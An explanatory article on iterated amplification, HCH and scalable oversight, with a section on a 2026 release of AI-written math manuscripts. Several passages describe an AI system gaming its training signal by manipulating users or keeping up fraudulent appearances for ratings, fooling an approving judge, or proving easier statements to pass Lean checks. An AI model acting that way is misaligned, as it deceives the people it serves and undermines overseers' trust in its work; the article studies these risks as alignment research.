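# Iterated amplification and related ways to train AI on questions people cannot label

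## Questions whose answers people cannot label

Iterated amplification is a proposal for training an AI system on questions that no person can answer or grade alone. A person answers each question with help from several copies of the current system, and the system then learns from those answers. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) described it in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI.

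A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Ordinary training changes those numbers in small steps so that the model's output improves by some measure. This requires a training signal, which is whatever indicates to a model during training how good its output is. The most familiar kind is a label, an answer or score that someone supplies as correct. Researchers usually take the signal for granted in theory, but OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a plain-language companion to the paper, points out that in practice something has to supply it. A model without a signal cannot learn the task, and a model with the wrong signal may learn to do something nobody intended.

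### Where training signals come from

Christiano and colleagues sort tasks by what can produce the training signal. For some tasks the signal is algorithmic, meaning that a program can produce it. A few lines of code can score a finished game of Go or check that a list of numbers is in order, and can do so millions of times with little computation.

No one knows how to write such a program for most useful tasks, but a person can often stand in for it. People can say what a photograph shows, and they can tell good driving from bad even though nobody has written down a formula for driving well. The paper calls these judgments a human signal.

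For other tasks, neither a program nor a person can produce the training signal. The paper calls these tasks "beyond human scale", and its examples include setting economic policy, advancing the frontier of science and managing the security of a large computer network. A single person cannot do these things, or take in enough of the relevant material to judge whether a machine has done them well.

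| Training signal | What produces it | Example with labelled answers | Example with rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | A program | Learning data structures | Playing games |
| Human | A person who demonstrates or judges | Classifying images | Driving "well" |
| Beyond human | No program and no unaided person | Long-term prediction | Designing a transit system |

The transit system is in the last row because nobody can reliably score a design on the day it is finished. Planners could score it to some extent by building the system and looking at the city later, but Christiano and colleagues note that each such data point takes about ten years to arrive, which is far too slow to learn from. A task's row has little to do with how hard the task is. Programs learned to play Go better than any person by using the result of each game as the training signal.

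### Demonstrations, judgements and rewards

A person can provide a training signal by doing the task or by judging someone else's attempt, and the two methods lead to different kinds of training.

In imitation, people demonstrate the task and the model learns to reproduce what they did. The demonstrations serve as labels, and each training step makes the model a little more likely to produce the demonstrated output when given the same input. The method is steady and easy to understand, but its weakness is that it aims only to match the person's own performance. Christiano and colleagues point out that a model could be trained to imitate human judgements of which design for the transit system is better, but those judgements may be very far from the best possible.

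Reinforcement learning doesn't need demonstrations. The model produces an output, receives a number called a reward, and is updated to make highly rewarded outputs more likely. Nobody has to know in advance what a good output looks like, so the model can find outputs that no demonstrator would have shown it. In a game, the reward comes from the rules. Where no program can compute the reward, people can supply it, but scoring every output by hand would be slow. Instead, people usually judge a sample of outputs, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The first model is then trained with those predictions as its reward.

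Judging a task is often easier than doing it. A passenger who has never driven can still tell that a ride was rough, so a system trained on passengers' judgements might learn to drive better than any of them. Such training can improve a system only until the judges can no longer tell better from worse, because past that point the reward model has only their mistakes to learn from.

One way around the limit might be to use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour, and then work out what they would prefer if they could think longer and knew more. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this would solve the problem, because it needs an accurate model of human thinking, including its errors. Nobody observes people's true preferences directly, so the data cannot show which model is right. At the time, the group saw no general method for tasks in the beyond-human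 row.

### Why a measurable stand-in fails

When what matters is too hard to measure, people commonly measure something related. The paper's example is a system meant to bring long-term benefit to society. No one can score an answer for long-term benefit, but users can say how satisfied they are. Satisfaction may well go along with benefit, so a developer might train the system to maximise reported satisfaction. Christiano and colleagues expect that a system trained hard enough on this reward may learn to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings.

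They connect the case to Goodhart's law, which they quote as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". To see how this can happen, suppose the rating of an answer is B + A, where B is the good the answer does and A is how much better it looks than it is. A may vary very little among the answers of a lightly trained system. High ratings then go with high B, and a developer who checks will find that the two correlate well. Training raises the sum without favouring either part. If a confident tone adds a point of A more easily than careful research adds a point of B, most of the improvement in ratings will come from A. Where the two conflict, as when the honest answer is unwelcome, B can fall while the rating keeps rising.

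How far ratings can be trusted depends heavily on how hard the system optimises for them. Picking the best-rated of three ordinary answers will usually give a better answer. But prolonged reinforcement learning searches among outputs quite unlike those on which anyone measured the correlation between ratings and quality, and it reinforces whatever scores well, whether or not it is good.

The satisfaction case is an illustration, not an experiment. The paper cites earlier work on observed failures, including a collection by Joel Lehman and colleagues of anecdotes from research on simulated evolution. It also raises the concern that the same mismatch at large scale could lead to systemic crashes, which is a conjecture about future systems.

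### Capability and alignment

A training method for the beyond-human row has to produce a system that is both superhuman and aligned. Superhuman here means better than any unaided person at the questions concerned, so a program can be superhuman at Go even if it can do nothing else. The system has to be more capable than the people who supply the labels because otherwise they could answer the questions themselves. Aligned means trying to do what the people it serves want, where "trying" describes what the system's behaviour works towards and implies nothing about an inner life.

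A system can have either property without the other. A model that faithfully imitates a conscientious city planner would inherit much of the planner's concern for the city, but would design transit systems only about as well as the planner does. The system that learned to manipulate its users may predict how people react better than any person can, but it uses that skill in ways its users would reject, and making it more capable makes the problem worse. A system that works towards exactly what the city wants can still recommend a ruinous tram line because it has misjudged the traffic.

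These failures look alike to someone who cannot check the work, because the ruinous tram line and a proposal that a system has shaped purely to win approval both come in plausible reports. They need different remedies, since more training on the same approval ratings might correct the ignorance but would strengthen the habit of seeking approval.

Research on this difficulty is called scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check unaided. Amplification is one proposal within it. Christiano and colleagues contrast their approach with writing down a reward and then training a capable system to maximise it. They want the model to learn the goal and the competence together, from how a person decides which smaller questions to ask and how to weigh the answers.

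### Seven hundred manuscripts

An AI model has now produced more mathematical answers than qualified people can check. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts, and a day later it took three of them down, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI had given about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and sorted the resulting manuscripts into 372 families of related results. Most results took the equivalent of about three hours of computation in ChatGPT Pro, one of OpenAI's commercial products, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

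Many of the results came with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. For these results the signal is algorithmic, because a program either confirms that the proof is complete or shows where it fails. The check takes little effort, even when the proof is long and few people could follow it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) counted 127 solved problems with checkable code, about a third of the 372. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), written after the withdrawals, gives about 42 percent of the main results. The counts may use different units, or OpenAI may have added proofs in between, but by either figure more than half of the results had no such check.

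For these proofs, the signal has to come from mathematicians, and it takes a lot of their time. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), a February account of its attempts at ten research problems, contrasts them with competition mathematics, where answers are short. A program can check a numerical answer against an answer key, but a research proof is a complete argument in a specialised field, and its correctness is hard to establish without expert review. Many of the October papers run to over 100 pages. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems on the list and could not understand the paper that claimed to solve it.

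OpenAI withdrew the three manuscripts because of a single sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. It also revised fourteen more, repairing proofs and correcting claims, as Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports. *New Math from OpenAI*, by the commentator thezvi (2026), places the withdrawn three in a group without Lean proofs, where one would expect mistakes to survive.

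Seventeen manuscripts out of 722 is a little over two percent. thezvi infers from the small number of known errors that the model checks its own work fairly well, since many mathematicians would love to find its mistakes. That inference is reasonable, but its strength depends on how much of the material people have read, which cannot have been a large part in the first days. Andrew Sutherland, an MIT mathematician quoted in Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), expects most of the results to prove correct or fixable and some to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the proofs that have no Lean version.

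Even the algorithmic signal covers less than it seems to. Lean checks the proof of a statement written in Lean, but a person still has to confirm that the statement matches the claim in the paper. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and published Lean code alongside it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compared the two and found that the code often assumes more than the corresponding results in the paper do. Stronger assumptions make a theorem weaker, so the successful check doesn't guarantee that the written proof is correct. This may matter little here, since Anders Hansen of Cambridge, who led the study, told Hindustan Times for *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) that he believes the code does contain a solution, though a different one from the paper's. The gap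 would matter more in training. If a model wrote both the statement and the proof, and its reward depended only on whether Lean accepted the proof, it could earn that reward by proving something easier than what people had asked for, which is the same problem as with user satisfaction.

Lean also cannot check whether a result is new or worth having. Martin Hairer, a mathematician on the group that advised OpenAI about the release, told Hindustan Times that a problem's importance eventually becomes clear from the new avenues it opens and how its proof helps explain other problems. That judgement may take decades, as it may for a transit system. A city choosing between two transit designs also has no program like Lean to settle even the narrower question of whether the reasoning behind a design is sound.

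## How iterated amplification trains a question-answerer

Paul Christiano illustrates a single step of amplification with a person who wants to know whether table salt or table sugar dissolves better in water. The person has a question-answering model, but it replies "I don't know" to this question. The person then asks it an easier one, how to measure solubility in water, and the model replies that one measures how much of a substance dissolves in a fixed quantity of water. The person next asks how much of each substance dissolves in a litre of water, and the model gives 360 grams for salt and 2 kilograms for sugar. The person compares the two figures and answers that sugar is about six times as soluble as salt.

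The model supplied all the facts in this answer but could not answer the question alone. The person worked out which facts would settle the question and compared them. Amplification means making a stronger but slower answerer by letting a person consult several copies of a model. Here the better answer took three calls to the model and some of the person's time.

Distillation then trains the model to produce such answers directly, without the person or the subquestions, using the question and the person's final answer as a labelled example. From one example the model would learn only a fact about salt and sugar, but after thousands of comparisons it may learn to compare substances in general. The person can then use the improved model as an assistant on harder questions. Iterated amplification alternates amplification and distillation, so each new model helps to produce the next training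 signal.

### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues write H for the person, X for the model, and Amplifyᴴ(X) for the system that H and several copies of X form together. To answer a question Q, H puts a subquestion Q₁ to X and receives an answer A₁. H then chooses Q₂, and so on for a fixed number of subquestions k, before giving a final answer A. The researchers store the whole exchange as a transcript:

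τ = (Q, Q₁, A₁, …, Qₖ, Aₖ, A)

The salt-and-sugar exchange is a transcript with k = 3.

Training X takes far more exchanges than a person could sit through. The group therefore trains another model, H′, to stand in for the person. From the transcripts, H′ learns to predict which subquestion H would ask next and what final answer H would give. They expect H′ to need much less data than X, because it only has to learn how to split questions and combine the answers. Four processes run in parallel:

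1. H answers sampled questions with help from X, and the researchers record the transcripts.
2. H′ learns from the transcripts to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place, so that Amplifyᴴ′(X) answers many more sampled questions. The researchers keep each question with its final answer.
4. X learns from these pairs to give the final answer when it receives only the question.

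The group keeps collecting transcripts from H and updating H′ throughout training, because H′ has to predict how H would respond to X's answers, and those answers change as X improves. If H′ were trained only on the nonsense an untrained X produces, it would have no examples of how H uses sensible answers.

At the start, X answers at random, so its help is useless and the combined system is about as good as H alone. But H can answer some questions without help, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into pieces that X can handle, and X learns the answers to these as well. At each point, the combined system is modestly better than X on its own. As X catches up, it becomes a better assistant to H, which improves the combined system that X learns to copy.

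The method relies on OpenAI's assumption that a person can break a piece of the task into clear smaller parts and can do very small instances of it without help. For example, a person might split the task of defending a computer network into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two could interact. After many further splits, the questions are small enough for a person to answer directly, such as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious.

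Training can be unstable because the answers X learns from change as X changes, and they include X's own mistakes. Christiano and colleagues made training more stable by taking the subanswers from a running average of recent versions of X. In their experiments, H could also return a question mark when the subanswers contradicted each other or did not determine an answer.

If all goes well, the final X approximates the answers of an exponentially large team of copies of H. If each question splits into three and the splitting goes ten levels deep, the lowest level alone would need 3¹⁰, or 59,049, workers. Training avoids assembling such a team by splitting each question only once and relying on what X has already learned to answer the parts. X also doesn't have to copy the splitting, and may find a shortcut that handles the question as a whole. The group considers this important because solving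 the parts of an interesting problem separately can be much less efficient than solving them together.

### One case worked through

One of the group's test problems shows how a single level of splitting can be enough. A permutation, written σ, is a rule that sends each item in a set to an item in the same set, with no two going to the same place. Here is one for the numbers 1 to 8:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
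|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(x) | 5 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

The notation σᵏ(x) means the result of starting at x and applying the rule k times. The task is to give this result for values of k up to 63. H splits each question by halving k, with an extra application when k is odd:

σ²ᵏ(x) = σᵏ(σᵏ(x))

σ²ᵏ⁺¹(x) = σ(σᵏ(σᵏ(x)))

Since 13 = 2 × 6 + 1, H can compute σ¹³(x) as σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x))). For x = 1, H asks X for σ⁶(1), and a well-trained X answers 5. H then asks for σ⁶(5) and receives 3. Finally, H looks up σ(3) in the table and gives the result, 8, as the answer. The question "What is σ¹³(1)?" and the answer 8 become a training example for X. Following the table for thirteen steps from 1 also gives 8.

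The final lookup is what the group calls a primitive question. It receives the correct answer at once, without going to X, and such lookups are how the combined system learns about the particular permutation. X never shows how it got the two values of σ⁶. It gives each in one pass, because it has already learned sixth powers from other training examples:

| Question | How H splits it | What X must already know |
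|---|---|---|
| σ³(x) | σ(σ(σ(x))) | Nothing, because three lookups are enough |
| σ⁶(x) | σ³(σ³(x)) | Cubes |
| σ¹³(x) | σ(σ⁶(σ⁶(x))) | Sixth powers |

Splitting σ¹³ all the way down would take 13 lookups, while training on it takes two calls to X and one lookup. The difference grows with k. Splitting σ⁶³ all the way down would take 63 lookups, but the training step would still take two calls and one lookup.

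The method also passes on mistakes. If X gets about 95 percent of sixth powers right and its errors are independent, roughly a tenth of the training answers for thirteenth powers will be wrong, because each answer depends on two correct calls to X. These training answers improve as X gets better at sixth powers. Christiano and colleagues saw this pattern when they plotted accuracy by recursion depth, the number of levels of splitting needed to break a question down completely. X was always somewhat less accurate than the combined system it was imitating. At each depth, the combined system was slightly less accurate than X was one level down, because it needed several correct answers from X. Accuracy on squares and cubes quickly approached 100 percent, and accuracy on higher powers rose later.

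### Five tasks and a hand-coded decomposer

The group tested the method on permutations and four other artificial tasks. A short hand-written program, instead of a person, played the role of H and split the questions, and H′ learned to imitate the program.

| Task | Question | One level of splitting | Queries to the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does an item end up after k applications of σ? | Apply σ half as many times, twice over | 7,000 |
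| Sequential assignments | What is the value of a variable defined from other variables? | Find the values of the variables in its definition and look up the result | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | What do a function's values add up to over all strings that fit a pattern? | Fill the first gap with 0, then with 1, and add the two sums | 10,000 |
| Union find | Which label belongs to the group that contains a given point? | Find a point on the way to the labelled one and ask for its label | 20,000 |
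| Shortest path | How far is it from one point in a network to another? | Find the first step, ask for the distance from there, and add one | 24,000 |

For comparison, the researchers trained other models directly on the correct answers. All the models started with problems of size 8 and moved up towards size 64 as they improved. In iterated amplification, X moved up whenever it predicted at least 85 percent of the combined system's answers, and its accuracy dropped for a while after each move. Direct training needed the same gradual increase in difficulty to finish in a reasonable time.

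The models trained by amplification learned all five tasks, with at worst a modest slowdown. Except for the lookups, they never saw the correct answers to the questions they were learning. OpenAI describes the aim as matching ordinary training with less information, so coming close to it counts as success.

The method needed about twice as much computation per question as direct training. Producing one training answer took between 3 and 10 calls to both X and H′. X then trained on that answer about ten times before the researchers discarded it, so producing the answer took about as much computation as learning from it. Training still took the same amount of time because a second machine generated answers while the first trained.

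Direct training used tens of millions of labelled examples. The hand-written program answered only 6,000 to 24,000 queries, roughly a thousandth as many. This is the most encouraging number in the paper, because a person's time is likely to be the scarce resource in real use. But the tasks had splitting rules that fit on a line or two. The group expects realistic tasks to need many more queries, and suggests that predicting a person's choices might take a high-quality language model. They still expect splitting to be easier to learn than whole tasks, since splitting a question with X's help can't be harder than answering it without that help.

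The paper lists four simplifications, and each leaves something untested.

Because a program took the place of a person, the results are no evidence that people can break interesting real questions into parts, or that a model could learn the messy ways people would do it.

All five tasks also have correct answers that a computer can find, which made it easy for the researchers to measure success. However, the method is meant for tasks beyond human scale.

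X learned by copying the combined system's answers. In many important applications, the group expects to train X on rewards from the combined system instead, and that kind of training may behave differently.

Finally, the training questions already included the kinds of subquestions that H would ask. The researchers drew a fifth of the permutation questions from each of the ranges 2–3, 4–7, 8–15, 16–31 and 32–63, so X had plenty of practice at every level that harder questions relied on. A developer who starts only with the questions people care about would have to work out which subquestions they lead to and add those. Otherwise, when X was used, it would get subquestions it had rarely seen in training.

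### Expert iteration and AlphaZero

Programs that learned board games had already used nearly the same loop. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) called it expert iteration in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*. A fast neural network, the apprentice, learns to imitate a slow expert, which chooses moves by playing out many possible continuations in a tree search. The trained apprentice then guides the search towards promising moves, which produces a stronger expert for the next apprentice to imitate.

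Their experiments with Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of a board, tested both halves of the loop. For distillation, they trained an apprentice on the choices of a search that simulated 10,000 games per move. The apprentice, which did no search, won 87 of 162 games against the search. For amplification, they used the apprentice to guide the search, and the guided search beat the original in 97 percent of games. The guidance made the search about half as fast, but the extra time cannot explain the gain, because the original search won only 56 percent of games when given twice as many simulations.

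Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, used a similar loop in AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind. AlphaZero's network looks at a board position and gives two outputs: a set of move probabilities p, and an estimate v of how the game will end. A search guided by the network produces better move probabilities π. At the end of each game the rules give a result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training changes the network's adjustable numbers θ to reduce the quantity

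l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The middle term is smallest when p matches π, so it trains the network to reproduce the search's choices without searching. The last term keeps the numbers in the network from growing too large. AlphaZero started from random play and overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish.

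| | AlphaZero | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model | The network | X |
| Slower, stronger system | A search guided by the network | A person consulting copies of X |
| What the fast model imitates | The search's move probabilities | The combined system's answers |
| External objective | The result under the rules of the game | None |

The last row shows the main difference. Even if the network and the search both favor a bad move, z still records who won, so training can correct both. In iterated amplification, no rule determines whether the final answer about a transit system was good. The only standard is H's own choices, which usually involve value judgements as well as facts.

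Christiano himself compared iterated amplification to AlphaGo Zero, the program from which AlphaZero developed, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017). He saw AlphaGo Zero as a proof of concept that training can start from a method that improves a model's decisions and need not start from a reward. If someone could find a method that also preserved alignment, repeating it might produce a powerful and aligned system. One reader objected that AlphaGo Zero stays tied to reality because someone eventually wins each game of Go. Christiano agreed that it was in a real sense "better-grounded" than iterated amplification and more likely to be stable, and said this was part of the motivation for the experiments.

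The 2018 results ease some of that worry, since training remained stable on five tasks although nothing corrected the final answers. But lookups helped keep it stable. Every question about a permutation reaches lookups after at most five splits, where consistent errors would show up. Shortest path is a harder test, because the program looks for the first step of a route by asking X the same question again. It gets a second candidate from X or at random, checks that each is a real neighbour, and keeps the one that seems closer to the destination. Training worked there too, but again with lookups to confirm which points were neighbours. A question about what a city should value in its transport may never lead to anything a person can look up.

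### Imitating the combined system or seeking its approval

In the 2018 experiments, X learned to imitate the combined system, just as AlphaZero's network learns to imitate the search. The combined system could also score answers that X proposes. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, calls the imitation version imitative amplification and the scoring version approval-based amplification.

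To train X by imitation in the transit case, the person and several copies of X would write a design, and X would learn to write what they wrote. With approval-based training, X would write the design by itself. The person would use other copies of X to examine the design's cost, safety and usefulness, then give it a score, which would be X's reward.

Even with perfect training, the versions would produce different results. Imitative amplification tends towards HCH, an idealised tree of people who consult copies of themselves (see the next section). Hubinger argues that the tree for approval-based amplification is harder to analyse because it contains trained models as well as people. The top of the tree is a model trained to get a person's approval. That person consults an older model, which was trained to get the approval of a person consulting a still older model, and so on.

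An approval-trained model might find ideas that the combined system would never have written but can recognise as good. It could also find answers that only sound convincing. A combined system that judges well makes this harder but not impossible. Hubinger notes that approval directly rewards a model for fooling the person, and that the method may at first look much better than it is if the faults in bad ideas take a long time to appear.

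How much approval-based amplification differs from imitation depends on how the judge scores answers. If the score measures only how close X's answer is to the one the person would have given before seeing it, approval-based amplification can tend towards HCH too. This removes an opportunity for manipulation, but also much of the reason for using approval, since a good answer that the person didn't expect would score badly. The safety argument is therefore easier to state for imitation, although Christiano and colleagues expected many important uses to need rewards.

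### The argument in four premises

The case for iterated amplification is an argument by repetition. Let Xₙ be the model after n rounds, and suppose that it is aligned. A person consults copies of Xₙ, and the resulting system trains Xₙ₊₁. If that round makes the model more capable and leaves it aligned, another round can start from a better position. For the process to end with a superhuman and aligned question-answerer, four things have to be true:

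1. **Assistance improves answers.** A person who can consult several copies of a model gives better answers than one copy gives alone.
2. **The improvement continues to superhuman level.** Repeating the process keeps producing better answers, without getting stuck before they reach that level.
3. **Combining aligned assistants keeps alignment.** If the person and each copy of the model are aligned, the system they form together is aligned as well.
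4. **Distillation keeps alignment at bearable cost.** A model trained on the combined system's answers or judgements remains aligned and keeps enough of the added capability, and training it does not cost too much.

Christiano and colleagues treat the first of these as their key assumption. In their example, a person comparing two transit designs could split the question into usefulness, total cost and possible risks, then split cost into construction, maintenance, disruption and effects on the landscape. To estimate construction costs, one copy of X could look for similar projects while another works out how this one differs. The splitting doesn't have to be efficient, because X can still learn from ten copies that do only 10 percent better than one.

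They also think that copies of a model should be easier to organise than people. The copies can work one after another when a task is hard to do in parallel, and each trains only to solve the problem it receives, so nobody has to manage office politics or conflicting incentives. Human organisations often outperform individuals despite those difficulties. This supports the idea that help is useful, but people in organisations can learn a subject over years and talk at length, and a copy that sees only one small question can do neither.

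A gain in one round does not show that gains will continue. If performance were a single number and rose by 10 percent each round, it would be about 2.6 times as high after ten rounds and 117 times as high after fifty. The gains could instead shrink until performance levels off well below superhuman, for example because some questions do not split into parts that a person can understand. In that case, iterated amplification might still be useful for training an assistant, but it would not solve the problem of questions that people cannot label.

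Distillation also loses some performance in each round, because X imitates the combined system imperfectly. If amplification improves performance by 10 percent and distillation then loses 4 percent, the net gain is 5.6 percent. If distillation loses 10 percent instead, performance falls by 1 percent each round. In Hex, the apprentice matched the search it imitated, so distillation lost little. For open-ended questions, the loss depends on how well a model can learn answers that took many people, or many copies of the model, to produce.

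The assumptions about alignment have to hold in every round, because a model that has acquired a different aim would help train its successor. The earliest useful versions of X learn from a person working almost alone, so a careless or ill-intentioned person would also spoil the process before any combining began.

How much computation a training method can acceptably require depends on the alternatives. Hubinger asks whether a team with a reasonable lead over its competitors could use the method without losing that lead. A method that needed twice the computation, as in the 2018 experiments, might pass this test. One that needed a hundred times as much could produce an aligned system and still have little effect, because most developers would choose a method that needed less.

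## What a person consulting copies of themselves could answer

Iterated amplification could fail because the training goes wrong, or because hard questions do not split into parts that people can handle. Assuming that the model copies the person perfectly in every round isolates the second problem. *Humans consulting HCH* (Christiano, 2016) describes a person named Hugh with a machine that answers each question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

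HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his early warnings about advanced AI, suggested the recursive acronym. With H for the person, as before, the definition builds up in levels:

HCH₀(Q) = H's answer to Q without help

HCHₙ₊₁(Q) = H's answer to Q when H can consult HCHₙ

These systems approach HCH as n grows. Each copy has limited time, such as a day, and starts with Hugh's ordinary knowledge and the question it received. Christiano offered HCH as the most precise description he had of a person's "enlightened judgment", but warned that it had plenty of problems.

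How much HCH could answer depends on whether the factored cognition hypothesis is true. It holds that many people doing short, mostly independent pieces of work can together do hard thinking. If it is false, HCH will miss some answers that a single expert could find, and better training won't fix this.

### Versions that use real predictors

Nobody has a perfect copy of Hugh, so Christiano also defined versions that replace the perfect imitation with something real:

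| Version | What it outputs |
|---|---|
| HCHᴾ | A prediction algorithm P's guess at what a person would say after consulting HCHᴾ |
| max-HCHᴬ | Whatever a reinforcement-learning algorithm A produces when it maximises the score from a person who can consult max-HCHᴬ |
| HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ | The forecast, from traders betting in a market, of what a person will say after consulting HCHᵐᵃʳᵏᵉᵗ |

HCHᴾ resembles amplification with imitation, and max-HCHᴬ resembles amplification with approval.

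HCHᴾ is easy to confuse with P's prediction of HCH. To predict HCH's answer about a transit system, P would have to forecast the outcome of an endless consultation that nobody has observed. In HCHᴾ, P only has to predict what one person would say after reading a few answers from P, and researchers can check this prediction by asking the person. The drawback is that the person reads P's mistakes. Christiano expects HCHᴾ to make worse predictions in general but to be easier to build.

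None of these versions can be more capable than the predictor, learning algorithm or market inside it. Christiano did not know whether they would be as capable, but he guessed that max-HCHᴬ probably would be and that the other two probably would not.

A reader of *Humans consulting HCH* pointed out that these versions are still ideals, which a developer can only approximate. HCHᴾ begins with P's learned prediction of how the person would answer alone. Each further level needs another round of training, so the full version would need infinitely many rounds.

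### Copies that stay available

In the original process, which researchers now call weak HCH, a copy answers one question and disappears. In strong HCH, the person can keep a reference to a copy, ask it another question, or pass the reference to someone else. A copy that has spent the morning on a river crossing for the transit system could then answer questions from the copies working on cost and on safety, and it would not have to fit everything it learned into one reply.

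References also let copies get around the limit on message length. A copy can store a large body of work across many other copies and pass on a reference to the first of them. Christiano's more general designs add a shared memory and let any copy run programs on it.

One reader worried that this makes the person unnecessary. If the assistant is already stronger than Hugh and can keep a conversation going, Hugh might get the best result by letting a single copy work on the problem for as long as it takes. The answer would then come from one long line of thought, so it would provide little evidence about whether many short ones can replace a long one.

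### A million days and three thousand years

People often explain HCH as a way to get what one person would conclude after thinking for a very long time. Suppose someone buying a house has hundreds of cities to consider, with dozens of neighbourhoods in each and dozens of features that matter. The buyer could visit every neighbourhood given enough time, or could divide the work among enough copies of themselves. Each copy could look at one feature of one neighbourhood, others could combine those findings into a judgement of each neighbourhood, and the copies could then compare the neighbourhoods in pairs until one was left.

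The comparison works because this choice is easy to split into parts. But a single buyer would also learn while searching, and might realise at the fiftieth neighbourhood that noise matters more than price. In HCH nobody thinks for more than a day, so a copy with that insight has to explain it in a short report, and a copy higher up has to see why it matters. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher who has defended this line of work, says the comparison does not have to be literally true, because the argument requires only that a large team of copies of a non-expert could be as capable as an expert. Christiano says that HCH can be thought of as a person thinking for a long time if all goes well, but that nobody knows whether it will.

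The number of workers grows very quickly. If each person works for one day and asks ten subquestions, the tree grows like this:

| Levels below the top | People in the tree | Total working time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 11 days |
| 2 | 111 | About 4 months |
| 4 | 11,111 | About 30 years |
| 6 | 1,111,111 | About 3,000 years |

The last row gives the human time needed for a single answer, and 10,000 such training examples would take about 30 million person-years. Distillation makes the scheme conceivable. With a model that already answers as a five-level tree would, each example takes a person only one day, so the same 10,000 examples take about 27 person-years in each round.

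### What repeated amplification can reach

Christiano uses ∅ for a system that outputs nothing and a raised plus sign for amplification. Amplifying ∅ gives ∅⁺, which is the person working with no help from a model. Amplifying again gives ∅⁺⁺, which is the person consulting copies of ∅⁺. Since ∅⁺ consists entirely of the person's work, ∅⁺⁺ does too, but with more of it. The same holds for every later round.

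Under mild assumptions, the sequence converges to a system Ω that another round of amplification would not change. Ω is very similar to HCH. No number of rounds can produce a system that can do something Ω cannot, so one can test the second premise, that improvement continues to superhuman level, without training anything. If no arrangement of copies of a person could do a task, iterated amplification from ∅ cannot learn to do it either.

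Hugh's other tools count as part of him here, so a library or laboratory may supply facts that he lacks. A model may also supply such facts. In the salt and sugar example, the model supplied the solubility figures, which Hugh's copies would have known only if Hugh did. A developer who starts with a model trained on a lot of text may therefore get further than HCH could, but the extra knowledge comes from that training, not from amplification.

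Christiano describes the limits more exactly with a notion of reachability. A policy is a rule that gives an output for every input, and Y ⪰ Z means that people would be at least as happy with policy Y as with policy Z in any situation likely to arise. This is a demanding comparison, since a policy that is better at mathematics and worse at law is neither above nor below the other. Z is reachable from X if either of these is true:

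- X⁺ ⪰ Z, so a single amplification of X is at least as good as Z.
- There is some policy Y that is reachable from X, and Z is reachable from Y.

An obstruction is a division of all policies into a lower and an upper group, such that amplifying a policy in the lower group never produces one at least as good as any policy in the upper group. Whenever amplification cannot reach some policy, an obstruction explains why.

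An obstruction can exist even if every round of amplification helps. Suppose policies are scored from 0 to 100, and amplification always closes half the distance to 80. A policy that scores 40 rises to 60, then 70, 75 and 77.5. Assistance improves the answers every time, so the first premise is true. But a policy that starts below 80 never reaches it, so if superhuman performance begins at 90, the second premise is false.

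### Knowledge that does not fit into a day

Christiano gives one obstruction that he can prove. Suppose his brain contains a random function f, which assigns 0 or 1 to every string of bits. Anyone can learn a string's value, but only by reading him the string at one bit per second and hearing his reply. If the amplification procedure lasts N seconds, the lower group contains every policy that uses f only on strings of up to N bits.

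Amplifying such a policy produces another that uses no strings longer than N bits. The new system can call the old one, which has the same limit, and it can question Christiano directly for only N seconds. If each round lasts a day, N is 86,400. The system then can't query f on a string of 86,401 bits after any number of rounds, and because f is random, its values on shorter strings give no clue to its value on that one.

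No one's brain holds such a function, but people may have something like it. A one-day interview may not reveal what a person would value after years of reflection, and more interviewers wouldn't help if each had to start over. Christiano accepts that this may be a real obstruction but does not think it is important. A very capable system could manage by understanding the basic things people want, such as staying in control of it and having time to work out their values. It could learn more about those values later by dealing with people directly. In the worst case, he says, the system would not know in detail what people consider terrible, so it would have to act very cautiously or risk doing terrible things in the short term.

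That reply is reasonable for a system that designs bridges or proves theorems. It is weaker for a question that is mainly about values, such as which neighbourhoods a new tram line should disrupt, because such a system would have to leave that question unanswered.

In an example that is harder to dismiss, Christiano asks how people could write a very good textbook on general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, if each of them has only one day and has never encountered calculus. The obvious approach needs at least one person who understands the theory, but it may be impossible to teach it in a day to someone who doesn't know calculus. The understanding would then have to be spread over many people, none of whom understands the theory alone, and together they would still have to write individual sentences that explain it correctly.

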